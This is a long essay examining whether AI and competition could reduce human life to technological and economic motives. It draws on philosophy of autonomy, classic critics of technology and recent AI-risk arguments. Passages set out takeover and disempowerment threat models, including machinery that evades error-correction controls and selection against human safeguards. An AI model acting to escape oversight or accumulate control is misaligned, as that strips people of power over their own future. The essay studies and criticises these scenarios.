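# Could AI Systems Fully Capture Human Intentions and Leave Life Only Technological and Economic Motives?

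## What does the claim say, and when does influence become capture?

The claim of total capture is that technology, driven by competition and by artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to shape what people want, will come to set every human intention, until people and all other living things act only from technological and economic motives. This is the extreme form of an old worry that machines and markets might come to supply human purposes instead of serving them. AI adds to that worry because AI systems rank much of what people read and watch, and people now ask them what to buy, whom to believe and what to do next.

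In March 2023, Forrest Landry, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, said in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181* that the apps on a phone may represent the intentions of its owner. Just as often, he said, they represent those of the builders, who want to show advertising, sell something or affect an election. Two weeks later, in *Transcript of EP 183*, he said that an app expresses the developer's agency first and the user's second. He added that search results look like help for the person who typed the query but may favour whoever paid to promote a link.

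Both examples are believable but modest. Someone who opens a weather app and sees an advertisement for boots can ignore it. Several steps separate that from the loss of all but technological and economic motives, and each step needs its own evidence.

### Intentions and motives

An intention is a settled plan or commitment to do something, rather than a passing wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates intention for the future (a critic means to finish a review by the end of the month), the intention with which someone acts (she types in order to write its first sentence) and intentional action (she types on purpose). Philosophers dispute how these fit together, but many stress that intending something involves a commitment beyond wanting it most.

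In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman rejected the idea that an intention is just a desire combined with a belief. "We are planning creatures," he wrote, who often settle in advance what to do later. Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans. A woman who has decided to take up running but hasn't chosen her shoes, route or time of day has a partial plan. A shopping assistant that settles which shoes she buys has influenced one of her intentions, within a plan she made herself. Influence over her decision to run at all would be much greater, and a count of shoe purchases would not distinguish between the two.

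A motive is the reason for which someone acts, such as love, profit, curiosity or fear. Motives come in chains. A nurse takes a night shift to earn money, wants the money for her daughter's music lessons, and pays for the lessons because she loves her daughter. The first motive in this chain is economic, but the last is love. The claim is interesting only if it concerns last motives, because nearly all paid work has an economic first motive, and did long before computers. An economic motive, then, is the pursuit of gain, income or market position as the end of the chain. A technological motive is the wish that a technical system work, grow or become more efficient for its own sake. An engineer has this motive when she speeds up a program that was already fast enough for all its users, just to make it faster.

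### What people want and what their actions serve

The claim could mean two things. In psychological capture, people come to hold only technological and economic motives. A nurse, for example, stops caring about her daughter's lessons and cares only about her pay or whether the ward's software runs smoothly. In functional capture, she loves her daughter as much as ever, but everything she does still serves the technological and economic system.

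A person's motive can differ greatly from the effect of their action, as in a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man earns a wage by pumping water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He knowingly poisons the household, but his aim is to earn the wage, not to kill them. An observer who inferred his motive from the result would be wrong, and so would anyone who inferred what people want from the economic effects of their behaviour.

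Landry's remarks mostly concern function. In the first interview he allowed that human intention might largely define the changes people make to the world with machines. But he said the machines' needs would also partly define those changes, because machines cannot last in a world that has become incompatible with them. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, an essay on the same argument, contrasts the explicit goals that designers optimise for with the implicit needs that outside selection favours, whether or not anyone wants those needs met.

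The functional reading becomes trivial if any economic effect counts as serving the economy, because almost every act has one. A funeral brings income to a florist, and a hermit buys bread. By that standard, functional capture was already complete in the Middle Ages, and AI has nothing to do with it. A version worth arguing about needs a condition that an act could fail. One candidate is that the act persists because it serves the system, and would die out if it stopped doing so. Under that condition, a florist's income from a funeral is not evidence for functional capture. A man who gives up a well-paid job for two years to nurse his dying father is evidence against it, as long as people keep doing such things.

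### From some influence to all of life

The claim also comes in very different sizes, which need different kinds of support.

| Degree | What it amounts to | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | AI affects many intentions | Experiments in which contact with an AI system changes what some people plan or do |
| Dominance | AI outweighs other influences on most intentions | Comparisons with family, law, income and habit, across many areas of life |
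| Total human capture | AI sets every intention of every person | A reason why exceptions cannot last |
| Total biological capture | All living things act only from technological and economic motives | An account of what such a motive would be in a creature that makes no plans |

Suppose an experiment found that advice from an AI system changed the plans of 20 people in every 100. That would be strong evidence of influence, but it wouldn't show what shaped the plans of the other 80, or whether the 20 would have changed their plans just as readily on a friend's advice. To show that AI is the dominant influence, a study would also have to measure the other influences.

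Evidence of dominance would still not establish total capture. A system can shift a population's average without ever influencing a large minority. Exceptions can also exist within one person's life. A man who lets a recommendation system do all his shopping may still choose his wife and his religion without it. Total capture allows no lasting exception in any person or any part of life, so establishing it requires showing that exceptions cannot last, not just finding more evidence of dominance. Landry tries to show this by arguing that competition selects for whatever machinery needs.

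Extending the claim to all biological life raises a different difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes unconscious or involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity such as a spider's, and the intentional action that people are capable of. A spider crossing its web has a goal in some sense, but no plan that it could weigh and drop, and a bacterium has less than that. Neither could come to hold profit as a motive, so for most of life the psychological reading does not apply and only the functional one remains.

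That reading already fits some animals fairly well. Rutt remarked to Landry that most of the world's birds, by weight, are domestic poultry. An industry determines a broiler hen's breed, feed and date of death, and in that sense her whole existence serves it, though she still pecks because she is hungry. Rutt also offered exceptions, noting that bacteria, nematodes, trees and grass all outweigh humanity, and that many of them play no part in any industry.

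### Capture, extinction and loss of power

Landry expects AI to end life, which is different from total capture. *How ‘Human-Human’ dynamics give way to ‘Human-AI’ and then ‘AI-AI’ dynamics*, which compiles excerpts from his argument, gives the conclusion as environmental changes lethal on the scale of the whole human species. After an extinction, nobody would act from love, but only because nobody would be left to act from any motive, including money. Capture requires living people who still form intentions. *AI does not have to kill humans to end the human future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the debate over extinction rarely includes the question of what "humanity" is. One reason to ask that question is the possibility of a future in which everyone is alive but every non-economic motive is gone.

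An AI takeover is different again, because people may keep all their intentions and lose only the power to carry them out, as a prisoner can still plan to go home but cannot leave. In the second interview, Landry distinguished the agency of those who own and direct AI systems, the agency latent in the systems, and the agency of the general public. He predicted that over a long period the agency of both owners and the public will converge to zero, while all of it accumulates in the machine. This forecast belongs under takeover, because people might still want exactly what they want now even if it came true.

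Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. It is also primarily a loss of power, but it could become capture through its effect on culture, since people learn much of what they want from the culture around them.

### How philosophers tell influence from loss of autonomy

Other people influence everyone's intentions, so a definition of capture cannot include every outside influence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* argues that no one would have autonomy, or self-government, if it required a person to be the ultimate source of her own desires. It requires only the capacity to assess those desires critically, which manipulation and social conditioning can interfere with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls the distinction between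 influences that interfere with autonomy and those that do not "extremely elusive": philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction are standard examples of interference, but not on why.

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in 1971. People have desires about their desires, and on his approach a desire belongs to a person if she endorses it. An unwilling addict craves a drug but does not want to act on the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt wrote, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). A willing addict has the same craving and no objection to it. Frankfurt's third example, the wanton, has conflicting desires but no preference about which one prevails. A person enjoys freedom of the will, in Frankfurt's words, when "he is free to want what he wants to want" (quoted in lecture notes from the University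 of Notre Dame).

Whether a person endorses his motives is a fair guide in some cases, such as that of a man who hates how long he spends on his phone every evening but cannot stop. It fails when an influence is effective enough to produce the endorsement too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that brainwashing could compel a person to endorse a motive, and that a manipulator could even make each of her endorsements highly responsive to reasons. Frankfurt revised his account several times. One later version relied on a person's satisfaction with her motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explain as an absence of restlessness or resistance. That does not help much here, because a competent manipulator would aim to produce that absence.

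Endorsement can also go wrong without a manipulator. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive because a person's wants shrink to fit what she can get, without her noticing. He distinguished this from a deliberate effort to want what is available, as a Stoic might make. Someone who has only had jobs in which software assigns the tasks, and who sincerely says she would want no other, may have adapted her preferences in this way. Elster also warned that although resignation among the ruled is convenient for rulers, this does not show that the rulers produced it. That warning applies to AI companies as much as to governments.

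Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes a case in which someone's values are changed without her knowledge. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value her work above almost everything else. Beth is just as gifted but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more output from Beth, so he secretly hires brainwashers to instil Ann's values in her overnight and erase the competing ones. When Beth reflects on her new devotion to work, she endorses it as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers. Yet it is natural to judge that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not. If that is right, whether values are a person's own depends on how she acquired them as well as on her present attitude to them. Beth's case is also very nearly a small-scale example of psychological capture, in which the university plays the role of the economy.

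Derk Pereboom drew a more radical lesson from manipulation. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he described four cases in which Professor Plum commits murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists steer Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they program him at the start of his life. In the third, his household and community train him to be selfish while he is too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom found no difference between neighbouring cases that could affect Plum's responsibility, and concluded that Plum is not responsible in any of them.

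Critics of Pereboom either look for such a difference or accept that even a manipulated Plum can be to blame. Pereboom's argument is about what Plum deserves, so it leaves room for the idea of capture. Although his conclusion seems to put everybody in Plum's position already, with or without AI, a reader who accepts it can still distinguish an influence that leaves a person able to correct her own mind from one that takes that ability away.

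### A working test

Some philosophers have tried to repair the endorsement view by adding conditions on how a person reasons or how her motives were formed. On one such account, a self-governing person can evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and can change her mind when she finds good reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is very hard to say which kinds of reasoning confer autonomy without presupposing what autonomy is. A test for capture based on these conditions will therefore not settle what autonomy is, but it can still sort cases, mostly through three questions.

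**Whose purpose does the influence serve?** Landry asks this about the phone. Nobody has to intend the purpose. Landry compares the direction that emerges from feedback between machines, builders and surroundings to the behaviour of animals that build nests without knowing why. A system trained to lengthen viewing time has a target, even if no engineer wanted a particular user to be awake at two in the morning. An outside purpose is not enough for capture, though, since a shopkeeper's honest advice also serves the shopkeeper.

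**Did the influence bypass reflection?** An argument gives a person something to think about, whereas a conditioned habit bypasses her thinking. Relying on an assistant is not in itself a bypass, because a person who follows advice has judged it worth following. Some bypasses are not sinister. The smell of bread leads people to buy it, and parents shape children long before the children can reason. Lies are a harder case because they work through a person's reasoning by giving it false evidence. Othello murders his wife on evidence that Iago has faked, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats Othello as the author of his act.

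**Could the person still revise the intention?** Iago's hold on Othello ends when Othello learns the truth, though by then he has killed Desdemona. A hold that continued after he learned the truth would be a worse kind of control. The philosopher Bernard Berofsky, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drew attention to inner states that undermine autonomy because they persist without the person being able to review them in light of experience. This question is also not enough on its own. A mother may be unable to stop loving her son, and followers of Frankfurt would say that a desire can be entirely her own even if she cannot bring herself to resist it.

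Influence becomes capture when it sets a person's intention for an outside purpose, bypasses or disables their reflection, and leaves them no realistic way to examine and reject the result. If only some of these conditions hold, it is still influence, though sometimes very strong.

### One purchase, reached in three ways

A woman buys an electric bicycle for 2,000 dollars. In the first version, she asks a seller's chatbot whether it would save her money. The chatbot compares the price with a year of fuel and parking, and she checks the figures against her own bills before buying. The seller profits, so the purchase serves the seller's purpose as well as hers. But this is persuasion, because the chatbot influenced her through her own reasoning, and she can still return the bicycle if she reads next week that the battery fails in cold weather.

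In the second version she never asks. For months a feed that ranks videos by viewing time has shown her cyclists on empty coastal roads. She opens it each night out of habit, she has begun to feel embarrassed by her car, and one evening she taps the buy button. The feed serves the platform and its advertisers. It partly bypassed her reflection, since she never decided to watch every night, though she did have a moment to reflect before paying. How serious the case is depends on the third question. If a fortnight without the phone or a sceptical remark from her sister would end her wish, the feed has influenced her. If she cannot stay away from it, and each doubt sends her back to more of the same videos, the case has moved some way towards capture.

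In the third version, somebody acts directly on her brain so that the wish for the bicycle appears at full strength and every doubt fades before she can consider it. She would say that she loves the bicycle, and she would pass Frankfurt's test. This is capture as long as the interference continues. If it stopped once the wish was in place and left her judgement intact, she might look at the bill the next morning and change her mind.

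The seller's records would show the same sale in all three versions, so a study that measures only whether people bought, clicked or agreed cannot distinguish them. Researchers also have to find out how the influence worked and whether the intention changes when the person has a good reason to drop it.

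## Why did earlier thinkers believe that technology absorbs human purposes?

The worry that machines might take over human purposes is much older than the computer. Between 1858 and 1964, five writers described how this could happen, and none of their explanations required machines to have desires. They traced it to the ownership of machinery, the care that machines need, how the world looks to people who use them, the habit of picking the most efficient method, and the comforts that industry supplies.

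### Keepers and linkages

In *Erewhon* (1872), the English novelist Samuel Butler imagined a country whose people had destroyed most of their machines after reading a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". Its fictional author concedes that a steam engine cannot breed, but replies that red clover cannot either without the bumblebee. He therefore counts the bee as part of the clover's reproductive system, and people as part of the engine's. People also carry out the competition between machines, because a manufacturer who keeps an old machine while his rivals buy better ones loses his trade. He has to promote good machines and scrap bad ones. Each purchase serves the buyer, but together the purchases produce ever more machines and ever more people who spend their lives feeding and repairing them.

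This mechanism does not change what people want. The stoker still shovels coal to feed his children, but his work also keeps the engine running and helps pay for the next one. This is functional capture, and Landry's later argument about the needs of machinery has much the same form.

It is hard to say how far Butler believed this. In a preface to the novel, he denied that he had meant to ridicule Darwin and hinted that his target was another book that reasoned by false analogy. He also gave the Erewhonians a rival treatise that describes machines as extra limbs, so that a man with a spade has a longer forearm. In any case, the clover analogy fails at one important point, because a bee cannot decide to give up clover, whereas the Erewhonians gave up their machines after considering an argument.

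Karl Marx had described the factory worker in similar terms fourteen years before *Erewhon*, in *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from his notebooks of 1858. Marx argued that the division of labour splits a craftsman's work into simple operations, which a machine can perform once they are mechanical enough. A worker directs a hand tool with his own skill, but in an automatic factory the skill lies in the machinery, and the worker watches over it and guards against interruptions. Workers become the "conscious linkages" of the system. The machinery determines their movements, and the owner runs it to increase the value of his capital.

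The worker therefore serves an outside purpose, but only during the shift. A spinner who follows the machine for twelve hours may want to go home the whole time. Marx also mentioned the workers' struggle against machinery, which they could hardly have waged if they had adopted the purposes it served.

Marx did not think that machinery must have this effect either. He argued that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. He also thought that capital "quite unintentionally" creates a condition for the workers' emancipation by reducing the labour each product requires. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, links his hope for emancipation to the British campaigns for popular education in the 1820s. These campaigns had made "general intellect" a common phrase, and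 Marx borrowed it for the shared knowledge he expected to weaken capital's hold.

### A world that looks like stock

If Marx was right, new owners could put the same machines to other purposes. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued that the problem was deeper. He accepted that technology is a means to human ends but found this definition incomplete, because modern technology also affects how things appear to people before they choose any end.

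Heidegger's examples are mostly landscapes. An old windmill turns when the wind blows but does not extract and store energy. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine does extract energy, and to the people who run it the river becomes a supplier of water pressure. In the same way, a tract of land becomes a coalfield and farming becomes a food industry. Heidegger called whatever appears in this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept ready for further use. He called the demand that leads people to treat everything as stock *Gestell*, which his translator renders as "Enframing".

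People can look like stock too, as Heidegger showed by pointing to talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. His best example is a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather did, but now works at the command of the timber industry, "whether he knows it or not". The industry needs cellulose to make paper for newspapers and magazines, which supply their readers with ready-made opinions.

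The forester may love the woods as much as his grandfather did, so the example by itself shows only what his work serves. But Heidegger also wrote that this way of ordering the world "drives out every other possibility of revealing". Someone who could see a forest only as cellulose would never notice its beauty, so he would have no reason to protect it for that beauty. This would be a route to psychological capture that didn't require anyone to persuade him.

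Heidegger did not claim that the process could finish. He wrote that a human being "never is transformed into mere standing-reserve", because people take part in the ordering themselves, and that what leads them to do so is "never a fate that compels". He offered no way to tell how far the process had gone. He answered the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape by saying that it is one only as an object for tour groups sent by the holiday industry. That may be true for some visitors, but not for a woman who scatters her father's ashes there, or for someone who goes because of Hölderlin's hymn to the river, which Heidegger contrasted with the power station.

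### Ellul and the one best method

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, gave the fullest account of how technology might come to govern choice. His book was published in French in 1954 and in English, as *The Technological Society*, in 1964. Its translator heard about the book from the novelist Aldous Huxley, according to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis.

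The book is about technique, which Ellul defined as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", for a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. Technique includes machines, but also filing systems, sales scripts and training plans for sprinters. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) complained that French writers who copied English usage said "technology" when they meant technique. He thought "technology" strictly meant the study of technique.

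People have always had methods, but Ellul thought the modern world differs because people deliberately compare them and look for the best one in every field. A cook who salts meat the way her mother did may never have asked whether another method would work better. Once somebody has measured how well three methods preserve meat, people judge her mother's method against those results.

Ellul then argued that people adopt the most efficient method automatically, without really choosing it. He compared this to arithmetic, where nobody chooses whether four is greater than three. If one method yields four units and another yields three for the same effort, the person in charge only records the result. Social pressure reinforces this, since people come to think it wrong to leave a better method unused. Rivalry does too, because those who keep the old method lose ground to those who drop it. Ellul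 quoted the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark that the atomic bomb was necessary because it was possible.

Technique also grows by solving problems that it has created, a process Ellul called self-augmentation. In his example from the English textile industry, the flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work so fast that they ran short of yarn. The spinning jenny ended the shortage, but spinners then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, which gave Edmund Cartwright a reason to build a power loom. The pattern extends beyond machines. Factories drew workers into crowded cities where life was hard to bear, and an entertainment industry grew up to make it bearable. Each step met a real need, but no one planned the series.

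The argument's most relevant claim about human intentions is that means replace ends. Suppose a school's staff want educated children. To find out which teaching method works best, they need something they can measure, so they introduce a test. Methods that raise scores become more common, and a teacher who spends a week on a poem that is not on the test looks inefficient. After some years, parents, inspectors and teachers may all mean high scores when they speak of a good education. The original aim has dropped out because it could not be used to compare methods, although nobody argued against it.

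Ellul thought that people would become material for technique at this stage. Vocational guidance fits workers to jobs, propaganda fits citizens to the state, and entertainment refreshes tired employees for work, so even relief from the system helps to keep it going. Most of this is functional capture, but Ellul also described people who admire efficiency for its own sake and so have a technological motive in the full sense.

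Yet Ellul did not think the outcome was certain. In a foreword to the American edition, he wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people recognised the threat and asserted their freedom, or if a general war or an act of God intervened. Sixteen years later, he insisted that the technological system is not closed. He wrote that a society like the one in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville*, where a computer rules a city and has outlawed love and poetry, was a myth and would never come about.

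### Needs that the system produces

In *One-Dimensional Man*, the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1964) tried to explain why people enjoy living under such a system, which efficiency alone does not explain. He argued that industry in rich countries provides a good life, "much better than before", so people see refusing it as both pointless and against their interests. Its goods also create habits, and Marcuse wrote that social control is "anchored in the new needs which it has produced". For example, a family buys a car, moves to a suburb where it cannot manage without one, and needs two steady incomes to pay for both. The parents now have their own reasons to want industry to prosper.

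Marcuse called a need false if particular social interests impose it on a person and if it perpetuates toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He considered most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest to be false, even if satisfying them was pleasant. He did not blame television for creating these needs, because he thought people were already conditioned when they came to it. Of the five writers, he came closest to describing psychological capture, because he argued that people adopt the system's requirements as their own wishes.

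That leaves the problem of who decides which needs are false. Marcuse answered that individuals must decide "in the last analysis", but only once they are free to give their own answer, and he refused to let any tribunal decide for them. A man's statement that he loves his car is therefore not evidence against the theory, because he may have learned to say so from the system. Frankfurt's test of endorsement failed for the same reason. It helps to look at what the man does when his circumstances change. If he moves to a city with good trams and sells the car within a year, the need controlled him less than Marcuse feared.

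Marcuse was unsure how complete the control was. He wrote in his introduction that contemporary society "seems to be capable of containing social change", but said he would waver between this view and the opposite one, that some forces might still break out. In the first chapter, he added that the machine's power is only the stored-up power of human beings, so the political trend could be reversed.

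### Who decides what a machine is for?

Critics often accuse these writers of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. Jedlička made the same criticism of AI scenarios in 2026. The second part of this view could be true without the first, since a society might freely choose which machines to build and then have to adapt to them.

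Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, defended roughly that position in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He took Ellul seriously but did not think technology had a will of its own. He argued that people build large systems without asking how much else they will have to change, then treat those changes as necessary. Cars need roads, fuel depots, insurance and traffic police, and few early buyers chose any of these. Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which organisations adjust their ends to suit the means they have. An electricity company with spare capacity may advertise electric heaters to households that are already warm enough.

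Winner proposed a remedy that would also let people test a sweeping claim about dependence on technology. Groups of people would agree to do without a chosen system for a time, to learn how they depend on it and which of their needs existed before it. A similar test would be to see whether someone still wanted an electric bicycle after two weeks without their phone.

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who studied under Marcuse, rejected the idea that efficiency determines how a technology is designed. He argued that several designs usually work and that social interests help decide among them. Some nineteenth-century factories used machines built for the height of children. After the law removed children from the factories, manufacturers built machines for adults, and nobody now counts the lost child labour as an inefficiency. Boilers on American steamboats killed or injured thousands of people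 before Congress imposed safety rules in 1852. Engineers then came to define a proper boiler by the safer design. In both cases, a political decision changed the standard by which later engineers measured efficiency.

Historians have found users doing something similar without any law. Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch showed in 1996 that American farmers jacked up their cars and ran belts from the wheels to drive washing machines and grinders. Claude Fischer's *America Calling* (1992) describes telephone companies that promoted the telephone for business and household errands and disapproved of chatting, until their customers' habits changed their minds. France's telephone authority designed the Minitel terminal mainly for looking up information, but users flirted with strangers on it.

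These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a technology has one fixed effect. They are weaker evidence against functional capture, because the French authority charged for the flirting by the minute. David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) also provides mixed evidence. Noble argued that American managers preferred one method of automating machine tools to another partly because it moved control from the machinists to the office. If he was right, managers did not choose the method for efficiency alone, but their motives were still closely tied to the economy.

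The historian Thomas Hughes argued that a young technological system is fairly open to social choices, while a mature one, with its investments, trained staff and dependent customers, is much harder to redirect. He called this "technological momentum." His view is consistent with both the farmers' example and Ellul's argument. It also means that examples from a technology's early years cannot show how much freedom people will have later.

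### From "favoured" to "nothing else can be chosen"

People favour efficient methods, but it does not follow, as Ellul's argument requires, that they can choose nothing else. Suppose a baker compares two ovens. One bakes 400 loaves an hour. The other bakes 300 but burns half as much gas in that time, so it can bake 600 loaves with the gas the first uses for 400. Each oven is more efficient by one measure, and the baker has to decide whether time or gas matters more before he can calculate which to buy. He may also choose the second for a reason other than efficiency, such as liking its bread.

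Ellul could reply that competition leaves the baker no choice. If twenty bakeries compete for customers who care only about price, a baker who indulges his own taste may go bankrupt. This is the best case for Ellul's step, but it depends on how many rivals there are, what the customers care about, and what the law permits, all of which vary from place to place. A law against night work, for example, binds all twenty bakeries, so none of them loses trade to the others by obeying it.

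Large parts of life also lack the rivalry that the argument depends on. A father reading his daughter a bedtime story does not look for the fastest way to finish, and he loses nothing if other fathers read faster. Ellul would answer that technique also reaches the home, through experts on sleep and child development. It does, and some parents follow a schedule to the minute. But parents can ignore this advice, and many do, so it does not take the choice away from them.

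Ellul's argument still supports the weaker conclusion that where somebody has measured the alternatives, the most efficient one has a lasting advantage, and people who refuse it often lose money, time or reputation. To establish that technology completely captures human purposes, he would have to show that these losses eventually exceed what anyone is able and willing to bear, in every part of life. He did not show this, and in his foreword he assumes it is false.

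### What carries over to AI

Ellul's mechanism applies to AI most directly where people did not previously compare methods. A man who wanted to console a bereaved friend used to write whatever came to him. Now he can ask an AI assistant for the best way to do it and receive a more graceful letter than his own. If he then feels that sending his own clumsy version would be careless, he is applying a standard of efficiency to a friendship. His motive may still be love, but neither the five writers nor their critics can say whether it would remain so after a hundred such letters.

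These thinkers describe a tendency and several ways it could operate, but they don't measure how complete it is. Measuring it would require recording how often people knowingly turn down the more efficient option, what they give up by doing so, and whether they still do so ten years later. Ellul collected no such data, and Heidegger would probably have seen the attempt to measure the tendency as another example of it.

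## Could competition eliminate every motive except technological and economic ones?

Ellul did not show that people would ever become unable to sustain the losses from less efficient choices. Later writers argued that competition could eliminate such choices even if everyone could sustain the losses and nobody was persuaded to choose differently. Groups that keep making these choices grow more slowly than groups that don't, so over many generations they lose influence or die out.

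### Races that nobody wants to run

In a multipolar trap, each of many competitors does something that harms them all, because whoever holds back loses. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) described the general pattern in *Meditations on Moloch*. People competing for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest drop out. The survivors' relative positions end up roughly the same as before, but they have lost the other thing they valued.

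In one of his examples, which the essay *Moloch* quotes, coffee plantations discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes their customers sick. The customers don't know about it, and the government has not yet regulated it. Suppose ten plantations each earn 100,000 dollars a year. The first to spray earns 120,000, because it can sell more coffee at a lower price. The other nine lose customers and start spraying to win them back. Prices fall until every plantation earns 100,000 again, but now the customers are sick.

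All ten owners may have hated the pesticide, and one may have sprayed only to keep paying for his son's medicine. So far the trap has determined their actions but not their motives. It begins to affect motives if an owner who refuses to spray goes bankrupt and somebody with fewer scruples buys his land. After enough such sales, only people who never minded the pesticide will run plantations, though no individual has changed his mind.

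Alexander took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which a god of that name devours people. The Language Log blog post *"Moloch's bargain"?* quotes him explaining that thinking of the system as an agent makes it obvious how far it is from being one. He also listed things that limit such traps. Competitors may have resources to spare, workers have physical limits that employers must accommodate, such as the need for sleep, firms need customers who are alive and willing to pay, and people can agree on rules. He feared that technology would weaken these restraints.

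A reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that his pessimism depends on assuming that people are completely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. Some conscience does help when acting on it requires little sacrifice. Nine owners who dislike the pesticide may gladly agree not to use it if the tenth does too. Their conscience helps less if the tenth refuses and can supply the whole market.

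The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), ten years before Alexander. He imagined artificial or uploaded minds that can copy themselves. Humour, art and play may have survived in humans partly because they displayed qualities that are hard to fake, which helped our ancestors win mates and allies. If minds could inspect one another directly, such displays would bring no advantage, and a mind that gave them up would have more resources for copying itself. Bostrom presented this as a possibility, not a forecast, and thought that preventing it might require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

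In Bostrom's scenario, psychological capture would happen through replacement. People who love music would go on loving it, but their descendants would make up an ever smaller share of the population.

### The needs of machinery that maintains itself

Landry applies selection to the machines themselves. Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, set out the argument in *The convergent dynamic we missed* under the name substrate-needs convergence. The substrate is the physical material something is made of.

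1. A future AI system keeps itself going. Its hardware wears out, so it has to make its own spare parts, and therefore has to run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that they require.
2. Such a system is a changing population of parts. New code and hardware keep joining it, and old parts acquire new functions when they connect to new ones.
3. The parts affect their surroundings in different ways. If an effect happens to help a part stay in use or get copied, that part becomes more common, whether or not anyone intended the effect.
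4. No built-in control can detect and correct most of these effects. Error correction removes the dangerous variants that it can detect, which leaves more room for those it cannot.
5. Machines and living bodies need different conditions. Chip makers melt silicon at more than 1,400°C, while computers run best in the cold, and human cells would die at either extreme. The surroundings therefore drift towards what machines need and away from what people need.

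Ellen contrasts substrate-needs convergence, which requires no plan, with instrumental convergence, the better-known idea that an AI system with almost any goal will plan to acquire useful resources such as computing power.

A purpose can arise in this way without anyone holding it. Ellen gives the example of *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats. When it infects a rat's brain, the rat loses its fear of the smell of cat urine and approaches it. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host. The parasite has no brain and the rat doesn't want to feed a cat, but the rat's behaviour serves the parasite because earlier parasites with this effect left more offspring. Ellen adds that a variant of machine code might spread more easily than the parasite does, because it could benefit the system it runs in. Human safeguards would then slow the system's growth,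 so selection would work against them.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry gave a more familiar example of a feedback loop. People publish a chatbot's most interesting answers, and the next version trains on them. One version's output thus influences the next, although no engineer selected it for that purpose.

He expects a similar loop in the economy, which he calls economic decoupling. People create the demand for technology at first, but later technology creates demand for itself. A data centre needs chips, a chip factory needs machine tools and power stations, and machines may come to design and order all of these. If machines also replace people in physical and mental work, people will have little income to spend, and their wishes will hardly limit what the economy produces. Technology would then exist for the sake of more technology, even if no person or machine had that as a motive.

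Most critics object to the fourth step. One replied to Ellen that an AI system could run many copies of itself, have them check one another's software and switch off any corrupted copy, so that errors would almost never accumulate. Ellen answered that such checks work for flipped bits but not for vaguer faults, such as a false belief or an unforeseen interaction between factories. Defenders of the argument also cite Boeing, one of whose airliners lost a panel in flight even after two fatal crashes had led to closer supervision.

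The Boeing case shows that controls can miss things. But airliners make many millions of flights a year and very few crash, so people can also keep the effect of errors small for decades. The argument's conclusion holds only if the effects that escape control are large enough, and selection for them strong enough, to overwhelm every correction. Ellen asserts this but does not measure it. He reports Landry's estimate that self-sufficient machinery would destroy whole ecosystems in less than 500 years, and supports it by noting, for example, that hardware can reproduce in days or months while humans take decades. Faster reproduction is a reason to expect faster selection, but the 500-year estimate does not follow from it.

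### When a society no longer depends on its people

Selection could also reduce the role of human purposes without any self-maintaining machinery. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI replaced people in one role after another, starting from today's societies. Their scenario involves no machine rebellion or sudden leap in AI ability.

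Their first premise is that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and unintentionally when they work and spend. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a shop's coffee because they want wages and customers have wages to spend, and they can do so without caring whether a particular customer enjoys it.

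In the economy, competition would weaken this connection. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may beat a rival that waits for a manager to approve each order. Investors will favour AI workers, which can be copied, over people, who need years of training. Expectations can speed up the change. If students think AI will soon do translators' jobs, they won't study translation, and the resulting shortage gives companies another reason to use AI. As less income goes to wages, businesses earn less by pleasing people who live on wages.

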